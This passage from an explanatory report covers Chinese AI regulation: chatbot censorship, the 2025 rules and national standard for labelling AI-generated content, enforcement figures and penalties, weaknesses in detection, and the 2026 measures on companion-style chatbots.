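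The refusals are better evidence of deliberate control than the praise is. A model is unlikely to learn a stock reply such as "Let's change the topic" from ordinary text, so the reply seems to come from a filter or special training. Still, Chinese internet companies were blocking references to 1989 long before 2023, so even a deliberate refusal may result more from older censorship rules than from the Interim Measures.

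A better experiment would hold the model constant. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numerical values set during training, so anyone can run a copy outside China without the company's filters. Researchers could put the same questions to that copy and to DeepSeek's Chinese app. Any difference in the answers would come from what the company adds when it offers the service to the public. Matching answers would be harder to explain, because they could come from the training text or from adjustments DeepSeek made to the model before release.

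## Labels for AI content and rules for human-like chatbots, 2024 to 2026

The filing system lets the CAC examine a chatbot before release, but it doesn't help someone who later mistakes an AI-made picture on social media for a photograph. China requires labels to address that problem. Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* traces the requirement to a 2019 rule on online audio and video, which required "prominent labelling" of inauthentic material. The deep synthesis rule extended the requirement to text, images and virtual scenes.

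The CAC published a more detailed draft in September 2024, which Zhang Tong covered for the SCMP in *China to require labels for AI-generated content as tech brings fresh challenges*. The final Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which set out who must label AI content, came out on 14 March 2025 and took effect on 1 September. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect the same day and specifies the labels in detail, including the height of the letters. The official notice of the measures, translated in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is dated 7 March and also carries the names of the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator.

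Enoch Wong reported on the final text for the SCMP in *China mandates labels for all AI-generated content*. The headline is correct for implicit labels, which every AI-generated file must carry in its metadata (descriptive data stored inside the file). Explicit labels are required only where a service could confuse or mislead the public. Wong gave digital watermarks as an example of the required hidden data, but the English text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) only encourages providers to use them.

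### Who must label, and how

Most public AI generators need explicit labels. The standard, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, lists chatbots, writing tools, voice imitation, face swapping, and image, music and video generators among the services that may mislead people. A written label must mention AI and say that the content is generated or synthesised. Text can instead carry a small raised "AI". Audio can carry a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI" (short-long, short-short), and a video must show its label on the opening frame for at least two seconds.

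The implicit label is a line of data in a metadata field called "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. It records whether AI made the content, which service produced it and the serial number that service gave it. It also has space for the name of the platform that distributes the file and that platform's own serial number for it. Two spare fields can hold security information, such as a digital signature that helps reveal tampering.

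AI services must add these labels and keep the explicit one in any file a user downloads. Article 9 lets them supply a copy without the explicit label if a user asks, but the service agreement must explain the user's duties and the company must keep a log for at least six months. Platforms must check what people upload. App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling documents.

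Users must declare AI content when they post it. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The European Union's AI Act places no direct labelling duties on platforms or app stores, as Bond and Ren point out in *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*, a comparison of the two systems by lawyers in Britain and China.

### An image posted on Xiaohongshu

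Suppose a user asks Doubao for a picture measuring 1,080 by 1,440 pixels, downloads it and posts it on Xiaohongshu, the social media app known abroad as RedNote. The explicit label must be at the edge or in a corner, with letters at least 54 pixels high, which is 5% of the picture's shortest side. The file's metadata should name Doubao's provider and give the picture a unique number.

When a user uploads a picture, Xiaohongshu must offer a way to declare AI content and remind the user to do so. It also checks the picture's metadata, and its next step depends on the evidence it finds.

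| What Xiaohongshu finds | Notice beside the post | Value in the implicit label |
|---|---|---|
| An implicit label identifying AI content | AI-generated (confirmed) | 1 |
| No implicit label, but the user declares AI content | May be AI-generated (possible) | 2 |
| No implicit label or declaration, but an explicit label or other traces of AI | Suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | No notice | None |

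In the first three cases, Xiaohongshu also writes its own name or code and a new serial number into the file's metadata. If another platform later distributes the file, that platform's details replace Xiaohongshu's.

If the user instead posts a screenshot of the picture, the new file lacks Doubao's metadata. If the user declares that the picture is AI-generated, Xiaohongshu marks it as possible AI content, even though the user knows how it was made. If the user doesn't declare it but Doubao's explicit label is still in the corner, the platform marks it as suspected AI content. If the user doesn't declare it and crops out the label, and Xiaohongshu's software detects nothing, the picture appears as an ordinary post with no warning to readers, although the user has broken the rules.

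The three notices therefore indicate how strong the platform's evidence is, and a picture marked "suspected" may be entirely AI-made. A picture that Doubao supplied without an explicit label under Article 9 would still get a notice on Xiaohongshu if its metadata was intact. Bond and Ren question whether this places too heavy a burden on platforms, which may have to add a visible notice when the AI service did not have to.

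### The platforms' announcements

The large platforms announced their labelling rules in the days around 1 September 2025. WeChat required creators to declare AI content and told readers to use their own judgement about posts without a declaration. It also banned users from deleting or hiding labels it had added. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, encouraged creators to add visible labels and said it would use metadata to trace where content came from. Weibo let users report unlabelled AI content, and Xiaohongshu reserved the right to label AI content that users had not declared.

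Engadget's *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material* relayed an SCMP article on these announcements. Chen has no confirmed byline on that article, or on any other about labelling or the misuse of AI. Her colleague Iris Deng reported in *WeChat targets deepfake celebrity scams in latest crackdown* that WeChat had deleted 532 pieces of deepfake content and closed 209 accounts that used the technology in marketing videos.

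### Compliance and penalties

According to the regulator, in the first four months of the labelling rules, AI services including Doubao and DeepSeek labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and platforms including Douyin and Weibo added notices to more than 220 million. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC bureau responsible for network technology, published the figures in February 2026 in an article that Geopolitechs translated as *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*.

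The larger number includes text, and many AI-generated texts and pictures never reach social media, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't mean that platforms missed nearly everything. But neither number measures how much AI content people posted without a label, which one would need to know to judge the system. Yu also cited a survey taken one month after the rules began, in which 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% found them useful as a warning. The secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee ran the survey, and the same committee issues technical guidance on labelling.

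In February 2026, TechNode (2026) reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. The next month, six platforms removed over 37,000 videos and added labels to more than 600,000, according to MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026). Those figures also cover unlabelled staged marketing and fictional scenes. In May, MLex (2026) reported penalties against more than 98,000 accounts for missing AI labels, missing news sources or undisclosed fiction.

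The biggest total came in September. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported more than 5.61 million items removed, over 49,000 accounts penalised and more than 2,400 websites and apps dealt with. This campaign covered false information, violence, impersonation and harm to minors, so the total can't be compared directly with February's.

Labelling their content would not have excused some of the offenders. The CAC's statement, reproduced in 每日经济新闻's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), includes accounts that used AI to make lurid versions of classic novels such as *Journey to the West*. The CAC objected to how the accounts had changed the characters and plots, and did not mention labels in that case.

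Companies have faced penalties too. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products, which Reuters identified as the apps Jianying and Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists regulatory inquiries, correction orders, warnings, and penalties for the individuals responsible. According to TechNode (2026), the CAC found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules.

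A small company in Sichuan fared worse when regulators ordered its AI chat and image service inside WeChat offline. The service added neither kind of label, HexCode (2026) reported in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*. The company had also skipped a required security assessment, so the case doesn't prove that regulators are gentler with ByteDance. HexCode concludes from the case that companies need to inspect the files users export, because an on-screen notice is not enough.

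The duty to label is also spreading to particular kinds of content. Since 1 September 2026, AI-made micro-dramas (series of very short episodes) have had to display a notice in every episode, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

### Missing labels and false alarms

Zilan Qian's review for the Oxford China Policy Lab, written after almost ten months of enforcement, is the most detailed independent evidence on how the system works. In early June 2026, Qian still found many clearly AI-made videos without labels on WeChat and Xiaohongshu. The volume of content helps to explain this, since Xiaohongshu alone receives more than nine million posts a day, whereas one CAC campaign removed 960,000 items of all kinds across the internet in two months.

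Taking a screenshot, converting a file or exporting it from editing software can easily remove the implicit label. Without it, platforms depend on users' honesty, human reviewers and detection software. Qian cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but only 55% when AI had altered part of a real one. Other detectors lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from unfamiliar models.

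Detectors also flag work made without AI. Writers on Xiaohongshu and Weibo have complained that platforms flagged work they wrote themselves, and some digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove that they made their pictures. Qian argues that false alarms can push people towards evasion tools, which make detection less accurate. Such tools are easy to find despite the ban. Sellers offer label removal on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and programmers share free tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

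Commercial incentives also weaken the explicit label. Jimeng AI puts a visible mark on free users' images and sells unmarked ones to subscribers. Article 9 permits unmarked copies if its conditions are met and does not forbid charging for them. The implicit label must stay in the file, but a subscriber's screenshot of an unmarked image has neither label.

Xiaohongshu has stronger reasons than most platforms to act, because automated accounts threaten the personal exchanges that attract its users. It handled more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026, including over 800,000 that involved accounts run by AI. Qian suspects that platforms whose income depends on traffic may tolerate more AI-generated material.

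Yu anticipated several of these criticisms in his article. He accepted that digital watermarks are more robust than metadata but said many small and medium-sized websites lacked the technical capacity for them. The regulator kept only the latest platform's details in the implicit label to limit storage and processing costs. For similar reasons, it did not make detection compulsory and relied instead on users' declarations and the traces that platforms identify. Yu also promised further work on watermarks and on getting platforms to recognise one another's labels.

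Academic defenders of the rules also present them as a compromise. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing quoted in Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, said the rules are meant to eliminate false and harmful information as far as possible without spoiling the user's experience. Zhu Fuyong, a professor of AI law, told Jiemian News for *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate* that they would "progressively close legal loopholes in the industry."

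Yu's explanation of the costs is reasonable, but the system works best for people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. A fraudster can remove both labels in a minute, and the rules set no minimum success rate for platforms that have to detect the unlabelled content. Qian thinks perfect detection is probably impossible and suggests aiming instead to keep AI-enabled disinformation low enough to preserve public trust.

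### Chatbots that act like companions

Labels address the risk that people will mistake AI content for something real, but someone can know that a chatbot is a machine and still become dependent on it. The CAC published draft rules on this problem on 27 December 2025. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, followed on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, lists the NDRC, the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator as co-issuers.

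The rules for human-like chatbots cover services offered to the public in China that imitate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating in continuous emotional interaction with users. The draft referred to "emotional interaction" without the word "continuous", and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that its effect would depend on whether it covered only AI companions or almost all chatbots. The added word suggests the narrower reading. A chatbot that answers a tax question in a friendly tone should fall outside the rules, but a general assistant that lets users create a lasting character may fall within them.

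These measures led to the changes to Doubao and Qwen that Chen reported in July. Caixin Global (2026) says the measures require limits on screen time and intervention when a user is in crisis, and that they prompted ByteDance and Alibaba to disable persona features.

The measures protect children most strongly. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, as Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports, or generate content for them that could encourage unsafe behaviour or provoke extreme emotions. The measures also ban verbal abuse and content that encourages self-harm or suicide, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), which runs China's annual internet summit in Wuzhen.

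Some of these duties resemble the older content rules, since a company can check a single reply for abuse or encouragement of suicide. Emotional dependence is harder to detect because it can develop over months of messages that are individually harmless. A provider has to watch how long and how intensely someone uses the service, which may mean monitoring very private conversations more closely. Carnegie saw the draft as a significant move beyond China's early focus on online content controls, though the 2023 rules on generative AI had already touched on over-reliance.

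Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing quoted by Xinhua (2026), expects the 2026 measures to encourage companies to stop maximising immersion and engagement and to develop healthier forms of interaction.
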